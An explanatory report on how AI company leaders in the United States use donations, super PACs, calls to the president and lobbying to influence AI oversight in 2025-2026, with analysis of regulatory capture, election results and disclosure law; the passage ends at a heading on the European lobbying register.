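# The political influence of AI company leaders and its effect on AI oversight

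## What counts as an AI leader's political influence, and when it becomes capture

The people who found, run and finance AI companies take part in politics personally as well as through their companies' lobbyists. They fund election campaigns, call presidents, sit on advisory bodies, accept government posts and help run cities. The officials they deal with often have power over their businesses. "AI leader" here means any founder, chief executive, president, controlling owner or major investor of a company that develops AI or supplies the chips and computing power for it.

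On 21 May 2026 President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), he had spoken since the previous evening with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta; Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI; and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left as White House AI adviser in March.

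### Corporate and personal political activity

Corporate political activity is what a firm does to influence government, such as lobbying, donating, funding research and joining consultations. An executive's political activity is personal when they do similar things in their own name, with their own money, time or reputation. The two often overlap. In April 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a blueprint for AI regulation, which Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, described as a further step in the industry's open advocacy. A reader could take the blueprint as his own view or as his company's.

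The distinction still matters because an executive can offer or threaten things that a government-affairs office cannot. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can settle the company's position during a phone call. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) puts Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at $130 billion to $145 billion. A billionaire can also give from a personal fortune without anyone at the firm approving it, while a board can question a corporate donation. Fame helps too, since officials like to appear beside well-known founders, and Musk owns the social network where he comments on policy.

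Personal activity is also less publicly documented. US lobbying law requires people to register only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time for a client, and a chief executive who occasionally calls the president falls well below that threshold. Most public information about the May calls comes from unnamed officials and from denials by the people those officials named.

AI oversight means the laws, regulators, testing bodies, courts and local authorities that can set limits on AI companies or penalise them. In the United States this power is divided among many bodies, which gives an AI leader many places to apply pressure. In the spring of 2026, Congress was still considering whether to pass a general AI law. The president can act by executive order, and several agencies want a role in oversight. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn,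 2026) described the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies competing to run the testing of AI models while the Treasury led the response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability.

The Commerce Department already had a testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies submit models to it voluntarily. States write their own AI laws, and Semafor reported in May that OpenAI was pursuing state-level rules with the White House's consent. Cities and counties decide on land and permits for data centres. A leader who fails to influence one of these bodies can try another.

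### The idea of regulatory capture

Trying to influence any of these bodies is ordinary politics. Scholars reserve the term "regulatory capture" for a harmful result, and they have widened its meaning over fifty years. The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement in 1971, when he wrote that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). He had in mind established firms that want regulation because a licence requirement or a controlled price keeps newcomers out.

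Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 research review distinguished a narrow sense of regulatory capture, in which a regulated monopoly comes to manipulate the agency that should control it, from a broad sense that covers any special interest's influence on any kind of state intervention. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in their 2013 volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, used the public interest as the test for capture. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) follows them in defining capture as a regulator serving an industry or another special interest instead of the public. Carpenter's work on drug regulation in the 2013 volume also dealt with "corrosive" capture, in which industry pressure weakens rules.

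Dickinson, a law professor, relies on Stigler's version of capture to argue against writing any AI-specific statutes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues against a single central regulator partly out of a similar worry, that powerful laboratories could sway it without any corruption.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-part definition that fits AI better because it covers rules that are too weak as well as rules that shut out competitors. Capture requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a bad law that legislators write without any help from industry is a mistake, and companies that lobby for a law that serves the public have influence, but neither case is capture.

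Wei and colleagues then sort the harmful outcomes by where they arise. Some concern the content of policy, such as an exemption for particular companies or a threshold so high that few models fall under the rule. Others concern enforcement. One interviewee recalled that Facebook had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements while the authorities failed, in some cases for ten years, to apply existing law to the technology industry. The rest concern institutions, that is, how government sets up its overseers and who gets a say in them.

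The first part of the definition is harder to apply than it looks. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the goals also included innovation, competitiveness, fairness and legal certainty, and a rule that serves one of these can damage another. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a phone call to the president and still disagree about whether it led to capture.

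Industry participation in policymaking does not by itself show capture either. Chalfant reported three views on how far AI executives should shape the rules. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, said that AI companies should be regulated and should never write the regulations. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said the problem was government's lack of expertise, which for now makes industry's knowledge of its own models indispensable. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group linked to a pro-AI super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), said that policy made without industry would be ignorant. Leamer has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Wei and colleagues also regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable.

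The same test applies to AI leaders who ask for stricter rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a federal agency that could block a model's release, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants a body like FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory organization, which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. If either scheme ended up protecting the leading laboratories in ways that harmed the public, the leader who proposed it would have captured AI policy, as would an executive who blocked a rule the public needed.

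Opponents of Hassabis's plan made this charge. Duprey reports that Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued to Trump that the new body would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They may be right, but all three run companies that would have had to deal with the body or sell chips to firms that did. Wei and colleagues had already noted that corporate accusations of capture can be self-serving.

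### What experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues did the most direct study of these channels in AI policy. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and foundations, and four with European and British policy experts. The interviewer showed each person a table of possible channels of influence and asked which were most relevant to AI policy at the time. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

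| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or hosting the researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts about AI systems | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
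| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events, ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence it already had. The majority feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening.

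The counts measure how many experts thought a channel important, not how much each channel changes policy. Wei and colleagues did not pick their sample at random, and they contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, so the study has no first-hand account of what executives wanted or believed they had achieved. They also listed no serving White House or agency officials among their interviewees. They asked about industry as a whole, and personal influence comes up only in passing. For example, one interviewee attributed an unnamed executive's weight in policy debates to a wide circle of relationships, and another thought that elected officials seek proximity to "the cool tech CEO".

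Some of these findings are also out of date. In early 2024, four interviewees rated donations as important, and one cited the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's promise to back candidates who shared its views. Chalfant reported that by April 2026, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were all moving into political spending. No interviewee in 2024 thought that companies were trying to shape oversight institutions, but almost none existed then.

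In July 2026 Hassabis published a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, and he briefed the White House on it. TNW's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* pointed out that FINRA is funded by the more than 3,000 firms it oversees and has some of their representatives on its board. The choice of who would run an AI equivalent therefore mattered a great deal. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that, in a call during the week of 17 August, Zuckerberg argued that the people appointed to the body should share the president's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to drop the idea. Trying to influence appointments in this way belongs in the institutional category.

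### From a phone call to a weaker rule

A claim that an AI leader changed AI oversight depends on four links. The leader has a resource, such as money, expertise, fame or command of a large investment budget. The leader uses it through a channel, such as a donation, a call or a seat on a council. An official then makes a decision they would not otherwise have made. Finally, that decision changes AI oversight by altering a rule, its enforcement or the strength of an overseer. Each link needs its own evidence, and journalists usually have the most for the first two.

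The order that Trump shelved in May is a good example of the chain. It would have let AI companies submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. Trump listened to Sacks, who knew the draft in detail because he had attended official briefings on it that same week despite having left office. At the briefings, Sacks reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the order. He then rang Trump on the Thursday morning and warned, as Kahn relates from press accounts, that voluntary testing would work as a licensing regime in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Trump postponed the signing.

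The last link is weaker. On 2 June Trump signed an order after all. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the May draft "nearly identical" to the final text, while O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, wrote that it was unclear that day how much had changed. These accounts are compatible, because the scheme stayed voluntary and kept its basic design, but the government lost up to 60 days to examine a model before its public release. Whether that loss harmed the public depends on how long good testing takes, and on whether Sacks was right that the longer period would have slowed American companies in their competition with China.

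Proof at the third link is difficult partly because officials and executives may already agree. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the callers repeated a view he already held. On 29 September Amodei, who had just called on the leading companies to slow down, lunched at the White House with Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg and others. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump promised that day never to stifle AI's growth, and announced a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology. Leaders on both sides of the argument had access, and the result stayed close to the president's own inclination. The most informative cases are therefore those in which an executive presses an official to do something the official is known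 to dislike.

The other obstacle is that nobody can know what Trump would have decided without the call. The May order had other problems, with agencies quarrelling over who would do the testing and some in industry asking why the Treasury had a leading part. The order of events is also disputed. Semafor's sources said that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House, with help from sympathetic officials on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reported Musk's reply that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign", and said that Meta had responded similarly about Zuckerberg. Their denials are consistent with Axios's timing if Trump had decided before he spoke to them.

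The timing of the calls can partly make up for the missing comparison, and the answer differs by caller. The case against Sacks is fairly strong. Invitations had gone out, and officials believed he supported the order. His call surprised White House staff, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Trump then publicly cited the lead over China, a reason Sacks had pressed on him. For Musk and Zuckerberg, anonymous accounts conflict with flat denials, and the public record does not yet show which call came first.

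## Personal donations and election spending

Donations are easier to trace than phone calls because US law requires campaigns and political committees to disclose who gave them money, how much and when. The filings usually show how much an AI leader gave and to whom, but not whether the gift changed an election or the behaviour of the people who won it.

### How an executive's money reaches an election

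For the 2026 elections, an individual could give directly to a candidate for Congress up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across the primary and general elections. A company may not give to federal candidates from its own funds, but it can run a political action committee (PAC), which collects capped donations from staff and can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election.

Super PACs have been able to accept unlimited donations since 2010, when federal courts held that money spent independently of a candidate does not corrupt that candidate. Their spending, mostly on advertising for or against candidates, is meant to be independent of campaigns, but since 2024 the Federal Election Commission has let them coordinate door-to-door canvassing with candidates. Companies may also give to super PACs unless they hold federal contracts, and their executives may give in their own names either way.

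The remaining route is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, an advocacy organisation that may do some political spending and usually does not have to name its donors. It can also pass money to a super PAC, whose filings then list the nonprofit as the donor.

These are federal rules, and states set their own. Texas does not limit gifts to candidates for governor, so Elon Musk was able to give Governor Greg Abbott more than he could legally have given a congressional candidate. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, put the donation at $5 million, according to Mesa (2026) in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*.

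### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks of committees dominated AI election spending in 2026. The first, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* that the group would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that had helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two heads, was also Fairshake's spokesman.

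Most of the money came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Smaller backers at the launch included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway. The network supports light regulation and a single national standard that would preempt state AI laws. It spends on Democrats through a committee called Think Big and on Republicans through one called American Mission.

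Political groups can announce more money than they have in hand. In April 2026 the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The same week, Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) put the main committee's balance at about $51 million. The Brockmans had promised $50 million, but by the end of September Greg Brockman had told OpenAI's staff that he did not plan to give the second half. He called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) attributed the change to intense backlash.

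Public First was formed a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Public First wants stronger safeguards on AI and opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws unless adequate federal rules replace them. It spends on Democrats through Jobs and Democracy PAC and on Republicans through Defending Our Values PAC.

The network's largest known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reported that Anthropic's gifts had reached $40 million by November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network's super PAC. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had together given more than $2 million.

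Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that Anthropic barred the nonprofit Public First Action from spending the company's gift on elections. Between April and June, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was then spending heavily in a New York primary. The nonprofit may have fully complied with the condition, but a large gift that pays for an organisation's other work frees the rest of its money for campaigns.

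The network favoring lighter AI rules got most of its money from personal fortunes, while the one favoring stricter rules got most of its money from a company, whose board can question the spending. Brockman's retreat suggests that executives can still face consequences from colleagues and customers for their personal donations.

### Musk's spending and Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc.

Musk gave far more than either network. He spent about $290 million on the 2024 election and then led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. In May 2025 he said he would do "a lot less" political spending in future. By mid-October 2026 he had passed his 2024 total.

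Estimates of his final figure differ because they cover different things:

- Mesa counted $445.6 million in federal filings up to 14 October, including money from a nonprofit that Musk controls.
- *The New York Times* reached $474 million by adding state records and tax filings. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I’ve done enough’: Musk’s midterm donations hit a record $474M*, noted that this left out undisclosed gifts and the last three weeks of federal data.
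- Bloomberg's total after the December filings was $486 million, as Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) relayed.
- CNBC's was $515 million, according to Porter (2026), in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed*, who added that Musk's super PAC refunded him $20 million after the election. The refund might explain part of the gap between the two December totals.

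Musk gave about $216 million to America PAC, his own super PAC, which runs a canvassing operation. He gave another $168 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, and almost all of it was spent helping Ken Paxton, the party's Senate candidate in Texas. In all, Musk spent about $212 million supporting Paxton, who lost to James Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988.

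In November Musk said he felt "pretty foolish" about the sum, though he said Republicans might have done much worse without it. Porter cites a BBC count in which 44 of the 106 candidates Musk backed lost. Nearly all this money went to ordinary Republican causes rather than to groups that campaign on AI, so it is a poor guide to what Musk wanted from AI policy.

Brockman's other large gift was $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, in September 2025. News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* (2026) put this at nearly a quarter of what the committee raised between July and late December. Bloomberg's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) gave the half-year total as $102 million.

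Trump cannot run for president again, so the gift could not help re-elect him, but it could help his party or bring the donor closer to him. MAGA Inc. spent $471 million on the midterms, according to Inquisitr's *Trump's super PAC MAGA Inc. spent $471 million in midterms Republicans lost* (2026). The Badger Project's *Hendricks gave $25M to MAGA Inc., her largest recorded political donation ever* (2026) repeats a *New York Times* report that cryptocurrency entrepreneur Eric Schiermeyer gave the committee $1 million and then discussed cryptocurrency with Trump over a private dinner. Schiermeyer is only one donor, from another industry, and the order of events does not prove that his gift secured the dinner.

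### What the published totals count

Published figures for the AI industry's spending on the midterms range from under $30 million to $250 million, and most are accurate for what they measure.

The lowest overall total is $72.3 million, which Gage takes from a tracker run by the publication *Transformer*. The tracker counts independent expenditures that AI-focused super PACs had reported to the Federal Election Commission by 6 November. Sataua's figure of $79 million, spread across 68 House and Senate seats, comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. It also counts independent expenditures, according to its notes at Citation Needed. The gap of nearly $7 million presumably arises because the trackers treat different committees as AI groups.

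Totals above $100 million include more than AI PACs' spending on federal races. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported that AI-focused PACs had raised $107 million by August but had spent only $55.5 million on federal races. The $112 million in *Election results* (White) is general-election spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs combined. The $250 million in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also combines the two groups and adds primary spending.

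The trackers disagree about which side spent more. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reported in late October that groups promoting AI had spent $29 million and groups sceptical of it $21 million. Gage attributes $27.9 million of the $72.3 million to the pro-industry side and $44.4 million to everyone who wants stricter rules, including populist groups that oppose both Anthropic and OpenAI. None of these totals includes money that nonprofits spent directly, or gifts to MAGA Inc. or Musk's committees.

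### The Bores race and the South Carolina Senate race

The two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, by Sledge's count. They spent $21.3 million of it on one man.

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of advanced AI models. In June he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, a seat in Manhattan. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, which adds up to slightly more than Sledge's figures. With other groups included, outside spending passed $40 million, the most in any House primary of the cycle. Bores finished second.

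Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had himself co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. If the aim was a Congress less inclined to regulate AI, the network gained little from the result.

Leading the Future's attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of the seat. Calvin's group campaigns for AI safety laws, so he had reason to prefer this explanation. Public First's $15 million is another obvious possible explanation for the rise. Brad Carson of Public First, in an article that Encode AI reposted, called the loss "a tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory", arguing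 that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future.

A primary like this can also influence legislators who were not on the ballot. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that sponsoring it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising, and that a rival network might spend more in response. Either expectation could change which bills legislators write, and election results would not show that effect.

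The industry's side grew cautious after June. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, although its network held $34 million. Its largest effort was in the South Carolina Senate race, where two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham (White counted nearly $4.1 million). Graham had taken the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" on the campaign trail and on a website of that name. A poll published on 28 October had both candidates at 48 per cent, and Andrews won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7.

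The race is the clearest case of AI money being used against the candidate who received it. It doesn't show that the money cost Graham the seat, because Democrats gained ground almost everywhere that night. She had also said in an August debate that the country needed to build data centres, so Andrews would have had grounds to attack her even without the donations.

In other races, both networks' advertising largely avoided AI, as Curi (2026) found in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. For example, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Republican running for a House seat in Texas, a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, had found AI ranked 29th among 39 issues that voters cared about, so an advertisement about something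 else was probably the better way to win votes. When the advertising avoids AI, a victory by a candidate like Gober does not show what voters think of AI regulation.

### Why a raw win rate misleads

Both AI networks had high win rates in the primaries. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won, one had lost and two were still waiting for their elections, according to a press article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Public First had won ten of its eleven races, losing only Bores's.

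Most of these candidates would have won anyway. A committee that backs 90 candidates, each with a 95 per cent chance of victory, can expect about 85 wins even if its money has no effect. Its win rate therefore measures how well it predicted the winners. The committee still benefits from its spending, because the winners know who supported them.

A spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, reported that its candidates won 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorted the races by how close forecasters had expected them to be. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million backed losing candidates. Brown, whom it helped unseat in 2024, returned to the Senate although the industry spent $64 million to defeat him.

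The general election showed the same contrast for the AI networks. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The table lists the closer contests involving Leading the Future and Public First, using figures from Sataua and White. Vote shares are as of 4 November, when Montana and North Carolina were still counting votes.

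| Race | Network and its choice | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7–51.1 |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7–51.5 |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000, in her primary | Lost, 46.8–50.1 |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won, 51.5–46.4 |
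| Florida 25th District | Public First for Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost, 46.4–51.5 |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First for Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000, in his primary | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won, 50.3–43.7 |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost |

Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. That is true if Moskowitz's seat counts as safe, but he won it by about five points, so it could also be counted as competitive.

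Party predicts these results better than the source of the money. Seven of the eight rows concern a Republican whom a network supported or opposed, and six of those seven lost. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener in California, while the Republicans it backed mostly lost. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so Republicans in close races would have struggled no matter who backed them.

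The same caution applies to two groups on the other side, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which attack candidates for being too close to the AI industry. All 11 of their targets lost, but both groups targeted Jon Husted, the Ohio senator whom Brown defeated, so the losses involved ten people, nine of them Republicans. Gage, who reports the record, warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. A fair test would compare each targeted candidate with similar candidates in similar districts whom no AI group had supported or opposed.

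### What contributions buy

Donors might want more than a candidate's victory. Research on American politics has looked at why executives give, whether legislators vote differently after receiving donations, whether donors get meetings, and whether companies profit.

Adam Bonica's *Avenues of Influence* (2016) used campaign records to compare the personal donations of Fortune 500 directors and executives with those of their companies' PACs. The PACs appeared to seek access, favouring incumbents and giving to both parties. The directors and executives were more inclined to support people whose politics they shared, and members of the same board often supported opposite sides. A personal donation is therefore weaker evidence of a business motive than a PAC donation.

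Business interests still influence personal donations. In *Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior*, Edoardo Teso tracked the personal gifts of about 400,000 directors and executives at nearly 15,000 US corporations. Executives became roughly 10% more likely to give to a member of Congress who joined a committee that handles their company's affairs. Ideology cannot easily explain this increase, because the legislator's ideology had not changed.

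The AI leaders of 2026 fit both patterns. Musk gave vast sums to one party. Leading the Future's donors used personal money the way corporate PACs use theirs, to support safe incumbents in both parties. Andreessen and Horowitz also gave elsewhere. Mesa puts their total federal giving for the cycle at $116.4 million, less than half of which went to Leading the Future.

The strongest evidence on donors' access to officials comes from a field experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet with constituents who were all donors. It randomly assigned whether each office was told that the visitors were donors or only that they were local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices knew the visitors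 were donors.

Kalla and Broockman's experiment assigned messages to offices at random, so the difference in who attended the meetings can't come from donors being better connected or living in friendlier districts. But the visitors were ordinary donors asking for meetings through an advocacy group, and the experiment didn't measure what officials did afterwards. The head of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would probably get a meeting without donating, though a donation may matter more with officials who would otherwise prefer to keep their distance.

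Donations seem to have a smaller effect on how legislators vote. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC contributions and votes in Congress. In about three out of four cases, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or seemed to be linked to less support for the donor's position. A legislator's party, beliefs and voters explained much more.

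Campaigns for national office in 2000 cost about $3 billion, while the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. If contributions could reliably buy policy, companies should have been giving far more. "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" concludes that most donors give for the same reasons people join causes or support charities. They like taking part, and richer people can afford to give more.

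That review predates super PACs, and election spending has since grown, but in AI it is still small compared with what companies invest. The $79 million that AI super PACs spent in 2026 was less than 0.1 per cent of what Meta alone planned to invest that year. Companies that expected a dependable return on election money would probably have spent more.

*Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), by Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch, tests whether companies benefit financially when their PACs support candidates. It compares companies whose candidates barely won with companies whose candidates barely lost, because the outcome of a very close race is nearly a matter of luck. If friendly politicians deliver favours, investors should bid up the shares of the first group. The paper also examines how share prices moved as candidates' chances changed during a campaign. Neither method found a benefit, and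 the results rule out an average gain larger than about 0.3 per cent of a company's value.

This is good evidence that firms do not routinely buy large favours with PAC contributions, but weaker evidence about a $25 million gift from an AI executive. Corporate PAC gifts are small and capped, most companies in the data were not facing a law written about their main product, and a small average return can include a few very large ones. The limit of 0.3 per cent is also a lot of money at the largest companies.

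### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI company is worth $500 billion. Congress is considering a bill that would reduce that value by $5 billion, and the bill has a 40 per cent chance of becoming law. Someone offers $25 million to a super PAC, hoping to stop the bill.

The $25 million gift breaks even for the company's owners as a group if it lowers the bill's chance of passing by half a percentage point, for example from 40 per cent to 39.5 per cent, because 0.5 per cent of $5 billion is $25 million. Any larger reduction yields a profit.

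Political donations make less financial sense for an executive who gives personally than for the company. A founder who owns a tenth of the company would lose $500 million if the bill passed, so the same gift would have to lower the odds of passage by five percentage points for the founder to break even. The other shareholders, and probably competitors too, would benefit without contributing. An executive who gives anyway may have large holdings across the industry, as a major investor does, or may care about the issue for other reasons.

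Even if the gift worked exactly as hoped, its effect would be very hard to detect. A researcher comparing bills that attracted such gifts with otherwise identical bills that did not would need about 150,000 bills in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a half-point difference. Congress enacts a few hundred laws in a two-year term. Share prices would not reveal the effect either. The expected gain of $25 million is 0.005 per cent of the company's value, while the smallest effect that Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch could exclude was 0.3 per cent, which would be $1.5 billion here, or sixty times the expected gain.

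A null result in studies like these is therefore equally consistent with gifts that are well worth making and gifts that achieve nothing, and donors can't tell which is which any better than researchers can. The same arithmetic applies when a donation backfires. If opponents turn it into a campaign issue, as Andrews did in South Carolina, and the bill's chances rise by half a percentage point, the company's owners lose $25 million on top of the gift.

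## Lobbying and private access to officials

Donors often give in the hope of a meeting, but AI leaders also get meetings without donating. In a meeting they can ask an official for something specific, which donors rarely do when they give to an election campaign. US law requires professional lobbyists to disclose their work in some detail, but it does not require disclosure of most conversations between officials and chief executives.

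### What US law counts as lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which Congress tightened in 2007, is based on the "lobbying contact", a spoken or written communication to a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior executive official on behalf of a client. The communication must concern a matter such as a law, a regulation, an executive order, a federal licence or a nomination. The president and White House staff count as officials, so a chief executive who phones the president to argue against an executive order has made a lobbying contact.

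Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, a person counts as a lobbyist only if they are paid to lobby, make more than one lobbying contact, and spend at least a fifth of their working time over three months on lobbying, including preparation. A chief executive who works 60 hours a week works about 780 hours a quarter, and would need to spend 156 of them on lobbying to meet the time threshold. An hour-long call to the president every week takes 13 hours a quarter, or less than 2 per cent of that time, so the calls alone would not make the executive a lobbyist.

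A company that employs a lobbyist, as federal law defines one, must register once it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. Registrants file quarterly reports that list their lobbying income or spending, their lobbyists' names, the issues they lobbied on, and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. They do not have to disclose which officials they met, when they met them, or what they asked for.

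Other records fill few of the gaps. The Obama and Biden administrations published White House visitor logs, but both Trump administrations declined to. These logs do not include phone calls. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the Freedom of Information Act does not give the public a right to records of visitors to the president's own offices. Presidential papers stay closed to requests under the act for at least five years after a president leaves office.

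The public learns mostly about the meetings that the White House wants to advertise, such as a Rose Garden dinner for technology leaders on 4 September 2025. Fortune (2025) listed the 33 people who attended. Reporters heard Trump tell the executives that his administration was making it "very easy" for them to get electricity and permits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Basks in Tech Leaders’ Spending Vows at White House Dinner* (2025).

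Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish the testing framework that followed Trump's June 2026 order, and that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. Smaller AI developers did not know which models the framework covered or who the "trusted partners" with early access to the most powerful models were.

Some parts of the US government have stricter disclosure rules. Anyone who privately lobbies the Federal Communications Commission about a pending rule must in most cases file a summary of the conversation, usually within two business days. This requirement applies to chief executives as well as hired lobbyists. No similar rule applies when someone privately lobbies a president who is deciding whether to sign an order.

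### The European register

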